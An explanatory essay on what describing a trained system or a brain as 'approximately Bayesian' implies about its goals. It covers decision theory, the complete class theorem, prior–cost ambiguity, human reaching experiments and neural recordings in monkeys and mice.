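# When describing a trained system as approximately Bayesian tells us anything about its goals

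## Beliefs, goals and three meanings of "approximately Bayesian"

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. Cognitive scientists have used it for several decades to describe perception and movement, and machine learning researchers now also describe neural networks as "approximately Bayesian", including language models and agents that learn from reward. The phrase describes how a system handles uncertainty. Whether we can also infer from it what the system is trying to achieve depends on which of several meanings the speaker intends.

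### Bayes' rule and the choice of an action

Bayes' rule needs a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Combining them gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the evidence is in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) derives Bayes' rule by writing the probability that H and E are both true in two ways, as P(E | H) × P(H) and as P(H | E) × P(E). Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives the rule.

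Odds are easier to work with when there are only two hypotheses. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose 1 patient in 100 at a clinic has a certain disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of patients who have it and 9% of those who do not. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. The clinic can also forecast the next observation by averaging the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which statisticians call the posterior predictive. If the test's errors are independent, a second test on a patient who has tested positive once has about a 16% chance of coming back positive.

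Whether the patient should have a scan also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If missing the disease is 20 times as bad as a needless scan, a 9% probability is enough to justify scanning. If it is only 5 times as bad, the clinic should send the patient home. The probability is the same in both cases, but the loss function, the rule that scores each outcome, is different, and it has to come from somewhere other than the evidence.

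Bayesian decision theory combines beliefs and goals. Given a reading x, the decision-maker picks the action a with the smallest expected loss, which is the sum of P(w | x) × L(a, w) over the possible states of the world w. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, illustrate this with an observer who must report whether a signal is present. The reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no signal and on 1 when there is. If both states are equally likely and both correct answers earn the same reward, the best policy is to report a signal whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, the point where the curves cross. Maloney and Zhang then halve the reward for correctly reporting a signal. The prior is unchanged, but the best policy now favours reporting "absent", and the cut-off works out to about 1.19. Halving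 the prior odds of a signal while keeping the original rewards would give exactly the same cut-off.

### Three readings of the phrase

Rahnev (2019), in *The Bayesian brain*, complained that nobody had defined the term in its title and that different authors used it differently. "Approximately Bayesian" has the same problem in machine learning. Most uses have one of three meanings, each of which can be illustrated with a simple clinical example.

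On the normative reading, "Bayesian" names the standard that a system ought to meet, or the optimum that its training rewards. If a nurse sees a positive test and puts the chance of disease at 90% when the correct figure is 9%, we can mark the answer wrong without assuming that the nurse did any Bayesian reasoning. Maloney and Zhang describe a long tradition in vision research of using Bayesian models this way, as benchmarks for people with the same sensory limits, without claiming anything about how the visual system works. The standard requires a well-specified problem. *The Bayesian boom*, a defence of such models, accepts that Bayesian norms apply only where the inference maps clearly onto the task.

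On the behavioural reading, "approximately Bayesian" means that the system's outputs match those of a Bayesian model over some range of inputs. Suppose the clinic tallies its records and makes a card that reads "positive, 9%; negative, 0.1%". The card agrees with Bayes' rule on every input it covers, but it contains no prior or likelihood. Maloney and Zhang describe a similar finding by Janetos and Cole, who identified two tasks in which animals came close to the performance of an optimal algorithm, but a very simple behavioural rule would have done about as well.

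The mechanistic reading is a claim about a system's internal processing. On this reading, the clinic's program stores the prior odds, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio and converts the product into a probability. *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla, 2024) defends a similar view of people, in which priors and posteriors are real mental states between sensory input and response. This view allows the brain to represent probabilities without listing them explicitly. A group of neurons could encode the mean and spread of a bell curve, or the brain could represent a probability by how often it draws a particular sample. A prior inside a neural network is likely to be similarly indirect.

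The card and the program give the same answers until conditions change. Suppose an outbreak raises the disease rate to 1 in 10. If a technician updates the program's stored prior, the program gives a posterior of about 53% for a positive test. The card still reads 9%, and will until somebody tallies new records. Evidence for the behavioural reading therefore does not establish how a system will behave in new conditions, which is easy to forget once the system is called "Bayesian". *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that this happens in neuroscience, where writers go from a useful description of a task to a claim about mechanism without the evidence to support it.

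Neither the card nor the program contains a loss function. Each gives a probability, and somebody else decides about the scan. A normative standard may well include losses if it covers decisions as well as forecasts, but those losses belong to whoever set the standard.

### The trained system and its training

With a trained system there is a further ambiguity, because the training process and the finished product can each be Bayesian without the other.

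Farquhar writes about Bayesian neural networks. The engineer treats the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, as unknown, starts with a prior over them, and infers a posterior from the training data. Predictions are averages over many possible settings of the weights. This inference is about the network, and a single network drawn from the posterior may only multiply the pixels of a photograph by fixed numbers and add up the results.

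The reverse can also happen. Suppose an ordinary network is trained, by small corrections to a single set of weights, to predict coin flips. Each sequence comes from a coin with its own bias, and all biases are equally likely. The network is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive. After h heads in n flips, this gives another head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), so 3 heads in 4 flips gives two-thirds. A network that reaches this optimum makes the same predictions as a Bayesian learning about the coin, even though the training kept no probability distribution over weights.

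In Farquhar's case, the evidence is the training set and the hypotheses are settings of the weights. In the coin case, the evidence is the few flips in the current input and the hypotheses are possible biases of the coin. A prior over weights is not a belief of the trained network.

### Training objective, learned goal and ascribed goal

"Goal" can also mean three different things. The training objective is the quantity that training optimises. A learned goal is an outcome that the trained system chooses its actions to bring about. An ascribed goal is one that an observer attributes to the system to make sense of its behaviour.

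Suppose the training objective for a warehouse robot rewards it for reaching its charging dock, which always stands beside a red door. The robot may have learned to seek the dock, to seek red doors, or to follow a fixed sequence of turns, in which case it has no destination in any useful sense. An observer in the original warehouse would say that the robot wants to recharge, whichever of these it had learned. Moving the dock away from the door would distinguish the three possibilities.

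The coin-flip network also has a training objective, the log loss, but this does not imply that the network acts to reduce its loss. It outputs a number when given a sequence, and the engineer kept its weights because they produced low loss. A network trained for prediction could in principle learn a goal, but accurate forecasts are not evidence that it has.

### Two alarms with the same behaviour

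Even if a system has both beliefs and something like a goal, an observer may be unable to work out either from its behaviour, as the example of two smoke alarms shows.

Let O be the prior odds of a fire, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Sounding has the lower expected loss when the posterior odds of fire exceed F/M. Since the posterior odds are O times the likelihood ratio, the alarm should sound when:

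likelihood ratio > F / (M × O)

The cost-weighted alarm has prior odds of 1 and counts a false alarm as four times as costly as a miss, so its threshold is 4. The low-prior alarm has prior odds of 1/4 and equal costs, so its threshold is also 4, and the two alarms sound on the same readings. From a complete log of readings and responses, we could infer the threshold but not the prior odds O or the cost ratio F/M, because any pair with F/M equal to 4 × O fits the log equally well.

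Suppose the true prior odds are 1, and an engineer enters that figure into both alarms. The cost-weighted alarm already used it, so its threshold stays the same, while the low-prior alarm's threshold drops to 1. If the sensor behaves like Maloney and Zhang's signal, the cost-weighted alarm still catches 19% of fires, with false alarms on 3% of the readings taken when there is no fire. The low-prior alarm now catches 69% of fires, with false alarms on 31% of no-fire readings. Entering the correct figure changed the low-prior alarm's behavior because it had been quiet due to a mistaken belief about how often fires occur. The cost-weighted alarm was quiet because it gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, a priority that no fact about the frequency of fires would change.

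| Alarm | Prior odds | False alarm cost ÷ miss cost | Threshold | Threshold with prior odds reset to 1 | Threshold with costs reset to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Low-prior | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed circuit | none | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom row shows a plain circuit with the number 4 built in. It has no prior to correct and no costs to adjust, yet nobody could distinguish it from the other two on the original readings. Experimenters who study people partly get around this problem by changing the rewards while holding the probabilities fixed, or vice versa. Researchers who try to infer the goals of artificial agents from behaviour alone face a much more general form of it.

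### The complete class theorem

The alarms' designers chose a prior and a set of costs. For a system without such a designer, an observer can still ask whether some prior would make its behaviour optimal. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the foundational results on this question, and such a prior exists more often than one might expect.

The results are based on comparing decision rules, each of which assigns an action to every possible reading. A rule's risk in a given state of the world is its expected loss when that state is the true one. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it, and it is Bayes if it has the lowest average risk under some prior. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside the class is dominated by one inside it.

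Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, sets out the version for a finite number of states, where the decision-maker may also randomise between rules. Every admissible rule is then Bayes for some prior. The Bayes rules are guaranteed to form a complete class if two further conditions hold. The first is that the lower boundary of the achievable risks contains at least one point, meaning a combination of risks that no achievable or approachable combination improves on. The second is that actual rules attain every such point, rather than only coming close. This second condition is not necessary, since Chaganty gives an example in which no rule attains one of the boundary points but the admissible rules, all of them Bayes, still form a complete class.

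The proof is geometric. With two states, such as fire and no fire, each rule is a point on a graph whose axes are its risks in the two states. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the region's lower-left edge, where we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the prior odds under which the rule is optimal. With more states, a plane replaces the line.

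Infinite sets of states need stronger assumptions. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, collect the main results. In one of Wald's theorems:

- the unknown parameter ranges over a closed and bounded region of ordinary space
- the probability densities vary continuously with the data and the parameter together
- the loss varies continuously with the parameter
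- the set of actions is compact, in a sense that Wald defines through the loss
- every prior has a unique optimal rule.

Under these conditions, every rule has a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every state. Without such conditions, this can fail. For example, when someone estimates the centre of a bell curve that could lie anywhere on the number line, and the loss is the squared error, the sample average is admissible, but no proper prior makes it optimal. It is only a limit of Bayes rules whose priors spread ever wider.

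Where the theorem applies, "behaves like some Bayesian" means little more than "does not waste performance". An alarm that sounds whatever its sensor reads qualifies, because it is optimal for a prior that gives fire a probability of 1. The theorem does rule out some behaviour, such as an alarm that sounds only on readings that point away from a fire.

The theorem also takes the loss function as given. If the loss changes, the same behaviour usually calls for a different prior. Multiplying every loss in one state by a constant, dividing that state's prior probability by the same constant, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 leaves the ranking of all the rules unchanged. The two alarms are an example, with a constant of 4. The observer therefore works out the prior afterwards to match an assumed loss, and that prior need not correspond to anything inside the system. The theorem also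 doesn't guarantee that the same prior will work for the system's next task. Maloney and Zhang emphasise this last point. They concede that a Bayesian model is not hard to construct once the data are in, and would count it as serious evidence against the approach if two experiments on the same quantity implied different priors.

### What "approximately" measures

Very few real systems follow Bayes' rule exactly, so most of the claims at issue include the word "approximately", whose meaning depends on the reading. In a normative claim, it refers to how far the system falls short of the best possible score. In a behavioural claim, it refers to the gap between two sets of outputs, and in a mechanistic claim, to an approximation in the procedure itself. Rescorla explains that computing the posterior exactly can require more time and memory than any realistic agent has, and gives the example of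 Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples one after another so that their frequencies gradually approach the posterior. Such an algorithm can be Bayesian in design and still be far from the posterior if it is stopped early.

Researchers have not agreed on how good an approximation must be before a model counts as approximately Bayesian, and Farquhar found no discussion of the question in the literature. The classic arguments for Bayesian reasoning do not help. One shows that a person whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens, but it only separates reasoners who obey those laws from those who do not, and it puts every approximation in the second group. Measuring the distance to the true posterior does not settle the question either, because different measures rank approximations differently. If the posterior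 has two separate peaks, one standard measure favours an approximation that fits a single peak closely, while the same measure with its arguments swapped favours one that spreads over both.

Farquhar proposes judging an approximation by how well decisions based on it turn out, which requires a utility function (a loss function with the sign reversed) and a stated distribution of data. This seems right, but the utility function that becomes part of the definition of "approximately Bayesian" is the evaluator's. A good score means that the system's probabilities serve the evaluator's purposes on that data, but we can't tell from it whether the system has any purposes of its own.

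The distribution of data matters just as much, because most published measures are averages. Researchers usually report the gap between a network and the ideal forecaster as excess log loss, in nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). An excess of 1 nat on an outcome means that the network gave it a probability about 2.7 times smaller than the ideal forecaster did. A network that matched the ideal forecaster on 9,999 inputs in 10,000 and was 10 nats worse on the remaining one would have an average excess of only 0.001 nats. On that one input, its probability for the actual outcome would be about 22,000 times smaller than the ideal forecaster's. If the input came from a fire that the ideal forecaster considered almost certain, the network would put the chance of fire at about 1 in 22,000, and an alarm relying on it would stay silent unless a miss was treated as about 22,000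 times as bad as a false alarm.

A limit on the worst case is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average. If the expected excess were at most 0.001 nats on every input, no probability in any forecast could be wrong by more than about 2.2 percentage points, however often each input came up. An error of that size could still reverse a decision when the posterior is close to the threshold. The average excess, however, depends on how often each input comes up. If the building's use changed so that the one bad input in 10,000 became one in 10, the average would rise from 0.001 nats to 1 nat without any change to the network.

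## People judging and reaching under uncertainty

Human experiments are a good way to try to separate beliefs from goals, because psychologists can control both what people learn about a task and what the task rewards. In the best-known of these experiments, Körding and Wolpert taught ten people a new prior without their noticing (*Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, 2004).

### A hidden shift and a blurred cursor

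Each person reached for a target with the right index finger. A mirror hid the hand, so people had to rely on a cursor that represented the fingertip. When the finger started moving, the cursor vanished and shifted sideways by a random amount. The computer drew each shift from a bell curve centred on 1 cm to the right, whose standard deviation was 0.5 cm. This curve is the prior. Halfway to the target, the cursor reappeared for a tenth of a second, and the person could use the rest of the reach to correct for the shift.

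On half of the trials, the cursor shown midway through the reach was a small, clear sphere. The other trials were split equally between a cloud of 25 faint spheres, a cloud with twice the spread, and no cursor. People saw where the cursor ended up only on the clear trials. The instruction on every trial was to get as close to the target as possible.

After 1,000 practice trials, people who saw nothing midway through the reach pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, almost exactly enough to cancel the average shift. They had learned the mean of the prior, although they all said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any shift.

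When there is a midway cursor, the Bayesian estimate lies between the mean of the prior and the shift that the person saw. If V is the variance of the person's visual error, and 0.25 is the variance of the prior (0.5 squared), then:

estimated shift = w × 1 cm + (1 − w) × seen shift, where w = V / (V + 0.25)

More blur increases V and so puts more weight on the prior. People's corrections followed this pattern. The table gives the visual error that Körding and Wolpert inferred for each kind of cursor, the resulting weight on the prior, and the best estimate when the seen shift is 2 cm.

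| Midway cursor | Inferred visual error (standard deviation) | Weight on the prior, w | Estimate for a seen shift of 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.36 cm | 0.34 | 1.66 cm |
| Medium blur | 0.67 cm | 0.64 | 1.36 cm |
| Large blur | 0.80 cm | 0.72 | 1.28 cm |
| None | no information | 1 | 1.00 cm |

Körding and Wolpert compared this model with two simpler ones. In the first, people trust the midway cursor completely. They would land on the target on average, however blurred the cursor was, but with more scatter. With the largest blur, their mean squared error would be 0.64 square centimetres, compared with 0.18 for the Bayesian estimate. In the second, people learn a fixed rule that turns each cursor position into a correction. They saw their final error only on clear trials, so they could learn the rule only from those trials and would then apply the same correction to blurred cursors.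 People gave the prior more weight with each increase in blur, which neither simpler model predicts.

Hewitson, Sowman and Kaplan (2018) replicated the main findings, so the behavioural reading has good support here, but the case for the mechanistic reading is weaker. People may already trust blurry things less before they enter the laboratory, which would push their corrections in the same direction. The visual errors in the table also come from the corrections that the model is supposed to explain. Körding and Wolpert acknowledge that a quantitative proof of optimality would need a separate measure of visual uncertainty, and they describe the match as qualitative.

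People can also learn a more complicated prior. Six others practised for 4,000 trials over two days with shifts that clustered around two values, 4 cm apart. At first they largely ignored the midway cursor, as if sure that it had not been shifted. By the end, a Bayesian model with a two-peaked prior fitted their reaches better than one with a single peak, and the fitted peaks were 4.8 cm apart. Körding and Wolpert report in *Probabilistic Inference in Human Sensorimotor Processing* that the 4.8 cm estimate excludes one person whose reaches fitted a single peak well. When they tried a prior with three peaks, people learned only some of its properties.

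### Measuring the loss function

We can learn almost nothing from the main reaching experiment about how people weigh large errors against small ones. When the posterior is a bell curve, its mean, median and peak are the same point, so the best aim is the same whether the penalty for an error grows in proportion to its size, grows with the square of its size, or depends only on hitting or missing.

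In another 2004 study, the same two researchers got around this by controlling how skewed people's errors were and recording how people adjusted their average aim. To see why this works, suppose that three-quarters of a person's shots land exactly where they aim and the rest land 4 cm to the right. Someone who wants the smallest average squared error should aim 1 cm to the left of the target, which brings the average landing point onto it. Someone who wants the smallest average distance should aim straight at the target. Someone who wants the smallest average of the error raised to the power 1.7 should aim about 0.69 cm to the left.

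The researchers found that the loss rose roughly with the square of the error when errors were small, but more slowly when they were large. A power law with an exponent of about 1.7 fits this pattern well, and so does an upside-down bell curve, in which the loss levels off. The two curves are similar over the range of errors people made in the laboratory but differ greatly beyond it. Under the power law, making an error ten times as large always multiplies the loss by about 50, whereas under the upside-down bell curve, all very large errors have about the same loss.

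To infer losses from aims, the researchers had to assume that people had learned the true scatter of their errors, that they chose the aim with the lowest expected loss, and that the loss depended only on the distance from the target. The aims alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions. In the example, a person who minimises squared error but believes that only 17% of shots stray, instead of 25%, will also aim 0.69 cm to the left. If we assumed this person's beliefs were accurate, we would wrongly conclude that they were relaxed about large errors, when they had underestimated how often such errors happen. This is the same ambiguity as with the two smoke alarms.

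Later work gives a reason to doubt that people care only about distance from the target. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* (2017) describes a task in which the explicit goal was to finish as close to the target as possible, but people seemed to weigh something else as well. The model therefore includes a second cost for moving the cursor away from where a disturbance has left it, possibly because an unplanned movement takes effort. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (2026), note that Bayesian models very often assume a squared-error cost and a bell-curve prior. If a model leaves out effort, someone who corrects too little to save effort can look like someone with a strong prior.

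### The transfer test

People may behave almost optimally without representing a prior or a likelihood. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is necessary for a Bayesian process but is weak evidence of one. They show how a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine perceptual cues almost perfectly. For example, a person who gets feedback after every trial could learn by trial and error how far to trust the cue in each situation they meet, which would produce a look-up table like the clinic's card of test results.

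Maloney and Mamassian propose testing for transfer by training people on some combinations of prior and likelihood, then introducing a combination they have not practised. Someone who holds the prior separately can combine it with the new likelihood and adjust at once, whereas someone with a look-up table has no entry for the new combination and must learn one from further feedback.

*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test by Sato and Kording that favoured the Bayesian account. People practised with one prior and two cues, one more reliable than the other. The prior then became wider or narrower, and people did 200 trials with the new prior and only one of the cues. When the other cue returned, without feedback, they immediately gave it a different weight from before, although they had never practised using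 it with the new prior.

Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder by asking people to learn two priors at once. Participants moved a net across a screen to catch a hidden octopus. The positions of white octopuses came from a bell curve centred on one side of the screen, and those of black octopuses came from a bell curve centred on the other. One curve was 2.5 times as wide as the other. Eight dots scattered around the octopus's true position served as the cue. In the first 900 trials, the dots had a standard deviation of either 0.6% or 3% of the screen's width. The last 600 trials also included dots with a standard deviation of 6%. People saw the octopus's true position after every guess.

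The 26 people in the first experiment relied less on the dots when the dots were more scattered or the prior was narrower, as Bayes' rule requires, but they relied on the medium cloud far too much. They gave the new, wider cloud slightly less weight than the medium one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.103). With the wide prior, the ideal weight on the dots works out to about 0.85 for the medium cloud and 0.58 for the new one, so the weight could have dropped much further. It did not fall significantly with further practice. This fits poorly with the look-up account, since people got feedback throughout and should have been filling in the missing entries.

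In a second experiment, 12 new participants heard in advance that one of the octopuses "tends to stay in a particular area" while the other moves around more. This time people gave the new cloud significantly less weight than the medium one (p = 0.034), with no sign of gradual learning. The hint was only about the priors, so it seems to have helped people see how the task was structured. They still relied too much on the scattered dots, as did another 12 people who practised with all three clouds from the start, so the new cloud's unfamiliarity was not the only problem. Kiryakova and colleagues could account for much of this over-reliance with a model in which people weigh the dots only by their own internal noise in using them.

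A person who misjudges how wide the prior is will put the wrong weight on a new cue, even if they combine the prior and the cue perfectly. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this error from a failure of transfer. They divided the change in each person's reliance on the cue by the change that Bayes' rule predicts from that person's estimates of the prior and likelihood. A score of 1 means full transfer, and 0 or less means none.

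In Lin and colleagues' online task, people guessed where a coin had landed in a pond from five splashes. After the learning phase, they no longer saw the coin's position, only a running score. In the first experiment, each person learned two priors, each paired with a different width of splash cloud, and was then tested on one of the priors with the other's cloud width. Lin and colleagues analysed data from 96 people, then repeated the study with 159 more. Participants who learned the priors one after the other had a mean score of 0.59, against 0.46 for those who learned them together. In the repeat, the medians were 0.52 and 0.50. Neither difference was significant, so the strain of learning two priors at once doesn't appear to explain the weak transfer in the octopus task, though it had seemed a likely reason.

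The second experiment used one prior and three cloud widths. It compared people whose new cloud was between two practised clouds in width with people whose new cloud was wider than any they had seen.

| Practised clouds | New cloud | Median transfer score, first sample | Median transfer score, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and wide | Medium | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Narrow and medium | Wide | 0.35 | 0.40 |

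The difference between the groups was not quite significant in the first sample (p = 0.08) but was significant in the larger repeat (p = 0.02). Someone who knew the prior and averaged the five splashes should give the widest cloud a weight of about 0.62, but in the repeat, people who had never practised with that cloud gave it a median weight of 0.93.

The high scores for the medium cloud are less reliable than they look. Individual scores varied enormously, and when a person relies almost entirely on the splashes, a tiny change in that reliance hugely changes the estimated width of their prior. Calculating the score also involves assuming the Bayesian model to estimate what each person believes, so the score can't be a fully independent test of the model.

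Lin and colleagues found that the Bayesian model fitted better than either a model in which people learn a straight-line rule from the splashes or one in which they rely on remembered examples. Yet someone with a full model of how the coins and splashes arise should cope equally well with a medium cloud and a very wide one. Lin and colleagues suggest that people instead learn an approximation to the posterior that works within the range they have practised. If so, people should handle an unfamiliar combination of familiar conditions reasonably well, but respond too little when the evidence becomes less reliable than any they have met in that task. They may do better with kinds of uncertainty they have dealt with all their lives, such as poor light.

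### Priors and costs that cancel out

Transfer tests measure whether people hold the prior separately from the likelihood. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested whether people hold the prior separately from the cost of errors. In colour science, metamers are lights with different spectra that look the same. Prior–cost metamers are different pairs of prior and cost for which the same behaviour is best.

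In the example of the stray shots, the best aim is 0.69 cm to the left both when 25% of shots stray and the cost follows the power 1.7, and when 17% stray and the cost is the squared error. Suppose a person practises under the first arrangement and the experimenter then switches to the second. Someone who has learned only where to aim can carry on, because the best aim hasn't changed. Someone who holds the prior and the cost separately has to relearn both, and may learn one faster than the other. If they learn the new cost first, their aim will move to 1 cm. If they first notice that strays have become rarer, it will move to about 0.38 cm. In either case it will return to 0.69 cm once they have learned both.

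People who keep beliefs and costs separate should therefore perform worse for a while after a change that doesn't require them to behave differently. An ordinary performance test would miss this, because both kinds of learner do equally well before the change and again once they have had time to adapt.

Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to an interval timing task and a visuomotor rotation task, in which the cursor moves at an angle to the hand. Researchers had traditionally explained both tasks in Bayesian terms, but the results supported that account only in the timing task. The rotation task closely resembles Körding and Wolpert's, so a person's reaches can look Bayesian even if the person doesn't have separate models of what is likely and what is costly. But the negative result is not conclusive, because a person who relearned the prior and the cost at the same speed might show hardly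 any dip.

The timing result is the best evidence here that something like a loss function can exist inside a person as a separate component, not only in an observer's description. If the experimenter announces new payoffs, people who store the loss function separately should change their behaviour immediately, without relearning how often each interval occurs. People who have learned only a policy would have to find the new best response by trial and error.

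### Goals supplied by the experimenter

The experimenter still set the goal in the timing task, as in nearly all of this research. Körding and Wolpert gave an instruction, and Kiryakova and colleagues awarded a point for each octopus caught. In *Motor control is decision-making* (2012), Wolpert and Landy describe reaching tasks with a target and a penalty region, in which people know beforehand how many points each is worth. Fast reaches are inaccurate, so any aim carries some risk of a penalty or a miss. The experimenter measures how widely a person's reaches scatter, then calculates which aim has the highest expected score.

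A person who comes close to that aim can evidently pursue a score that somebody else has defined, but the model doesn't explain why they would want to. Participants in the first octopus experiment received course credits or £10, and presumably took part more for that reward than out of interest in the task.

People do not always pursue the assigned goal even within the task. On some trials, Kiryakova and colleagues showed no dots, so participants had only the prior to go on. They would then have caught the most octopuses by putting the net at the centre of the prior every time. In the first experiment, though, the typical person's guesses were spread about as widely as the octopuses, with median standard deviations of 1.4% of the screen's width for the narrow prior and 2.5% for the wide one. Kiryakova and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that people had learned the priors, but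 someone trying only to maximise their score would not have spread their guesses this way. Participants may have been imitating the octopuses' movements or following recent positions.

The loss function that researchers infer also depends on the feedback they give participants. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (2017), Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues shifted a cursor by amounts drawn from a skewed distribution, so the average shift differed from the most common one. People who saw the size of their errors corrected for the average shift, which minimises squared error. People who learned only whether they had hit the target corrected for the most common shift, which gives the most hits.

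A third group received both kinds of feedback, including money for hitting the target. They kept correcting for the average shift and repeatedly missed. In the example of the stray shots, this is like aiming 1 cm to the left and missing every time, when aiming straight at the target would hit three times in four. A researcher who knew only about the payments would have predicted the wrong aim for this group.

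Cashaback and colleagues found two different loss functions for the same reaching movement, depending on the feedback people received. This is a problem for treating an inferred loss as a person's lasting goal. A loss fitted only to the group that saw its errors would have predicted the wrong aim for people who learned only whether they had hit the target.

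## Neural evidence and the dispute over whether the brain is Bayesian

Transfer tests gave mixed evidence on whether people store a prior or have only learned the responses a prior would produce. Recordings of brain activity allow a more direct test of the mechanistic reading. Researchers need to find neural activity that represents a prior or a degree of uncertainty, then show that it varies from trial to trial as that quantity should and that it affects the subject's choice.

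### Uncertainty in visual cortex

Rescorla describes one scheme for encoding uncertainty in a group of neurons. Each neuron has a preferred value of the stimulus, and the estimate is the average of these values, weighted by the number of spikes each neuron fires. The variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes. Suppose neurons that prefer tilts of 80°, 90° and 100° fire 5, 10 and 5 spikes on one trial and 10, 20 and 10 on another. The estimate is 90° both times, but the variance on the second trial is half as large.

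Reading uncertainty out of neural activity does not show that the brain uses it. A faint image usually produces fewer spikes, so software could learn to estimate uncertainty from the spikes even if the animal acted only on its best guess. A good test therefore needs a task in which uncertainty changes the right answer, and it needs to compare trials with the same stimulus.

Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020), in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, met both requirements. They recorded from groups of neurons in monkeys sorting patterns into two categories by tilt. Both categories were centred on the same angle, but the tilts in one were much more spread out. With spreads of 3° and 15°, for example, an ideal observer whose measurements have a standard deviation of 2° should answer "narrow" whenever the measured tilt is within about 6° of the centre. If the standard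 deviation is 10°, that range should widen to about 13°.

Walker and colleagues decoded a likelihood function from the activity on each trial. This function gives the probability of that activity under every possible tilt. The full function predicted the monkeys' decisions better than a single best estimate of the tilt. This was still true among trials with the same actual tilt, so differences in tilt alone do not explain the result.

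Researchers can also test a Bayesian model against the shape of the uncertainty they decode from brain activity. Chetverikov and Jehee (2023), in *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, proposed that people judge the direction of a moving object partly from the streak it leaves. A vertical streak could come from something moving up or down, so a Bayesian observer's probability distribution over directions should sometimes have two peaks. Chetverikov and Jehee found two-peaked distributions in scans of people's visual cortex, and the peaks predicted the direction and size of those people's errors.

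### A prior across the mouse brain

These two studies concern uncertainty about what the animal or person is seeing. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for the prior instead, using data from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration whose members run the same mouse experiment.

A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a delay for a wrong one. For the first 90 trials, both sides were equally likely. After that, the pattern appeared on the right with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, which switched without warning every 20 to 100 trials. On about 11% of trials the pattern had no contrast, so the mouse could use only recent history to choose a side.

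The mice chose correctly on 58.7% of these invisible trials. A simulated observer that knew the structure of the task and chose each side with the probability given by its inferred prior would have scored 61.1%. The mice also recovered about half as fast as this observer after a switch. Recent history affected their choices most when the pattern was invisible and hardly at all at full contrast. A prior should have this effect. Findling and colleagues argue that a simple habit of turning one way would instead have shifted choices equally at every contrast.

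The electrode recordings covered 242 brain regions in 139 mice. Findling and colleagues tried to decode the ideal observer's prior from activity between 0.6 and 0.1 seconds before each pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 regions (30.2%), ranging from early visual areas to areas that control movement. Neural recordings and the prior both drift slowly, which can produce false matches, so the researchers compared each result with 1,000 artificial sessions built from sequences of patterns that the mouse had never seen.

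This first map did not correct for the number of regions tested, so about 12 would pass by chance. A stricter analysis, which added imaging data from six mice, left 58 regions (24.0%). The researchers also checked whether the neural activity only reflected the mouse leaning towards the side it expected. Video of the mice predicted the prior in 38% of the sessions with usable footage, but neural activity also predicted the part of the prior that the video could not.

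On invisible trials, the decoded prior predicted which way the mouse would turn. This is evidence that the signal affects the choice, but the researchers did not stimulate or silence any of these regions to see whether the choice changed. They also decoded the logarithm of the prior odds in 92 regions. Logarithms would make Bayes' rule easy for neurons to compute, because multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio becomes addition. For example, a prior of 0.8 has log odds of 1.39, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.10, which gives posterior odds of 12 to 1. Of the 40 regions that carried the stimulus, 25 also carried the prior, but nobody has yet seen these regions perform the addition.

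The mice departed from Bayesian inference in how they estimated the prior. A weighted average of their own recent choices, with weights that fade over about five trials, explained their behaviour better than the ideal observer's prior. An ideal observer that gets no water knows that the pattern was on the other side, and updates towards that side. The mice updated towards the side they had wrongly chosen, so they did worse after an error than after a correct choice. After errors, the decoded neural signal also shifted towards the wrongly chosen side.

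In this task, averaging recent choices with the best rate of fading, which was close to the one the mice used, gives performance only 1.9% below the optimum. The shortfall could be far larger in other tasks. If the pattern strictly alternated between left and right, the average would always lean slightly towards the wrong side, while an observer that could learn the alternation would soon be right every time. The mouse results therefore support one part of the mechanistic reading, that an internal state works like a prior, but count against another, that Bayes' rule sets this state from trial to trial.

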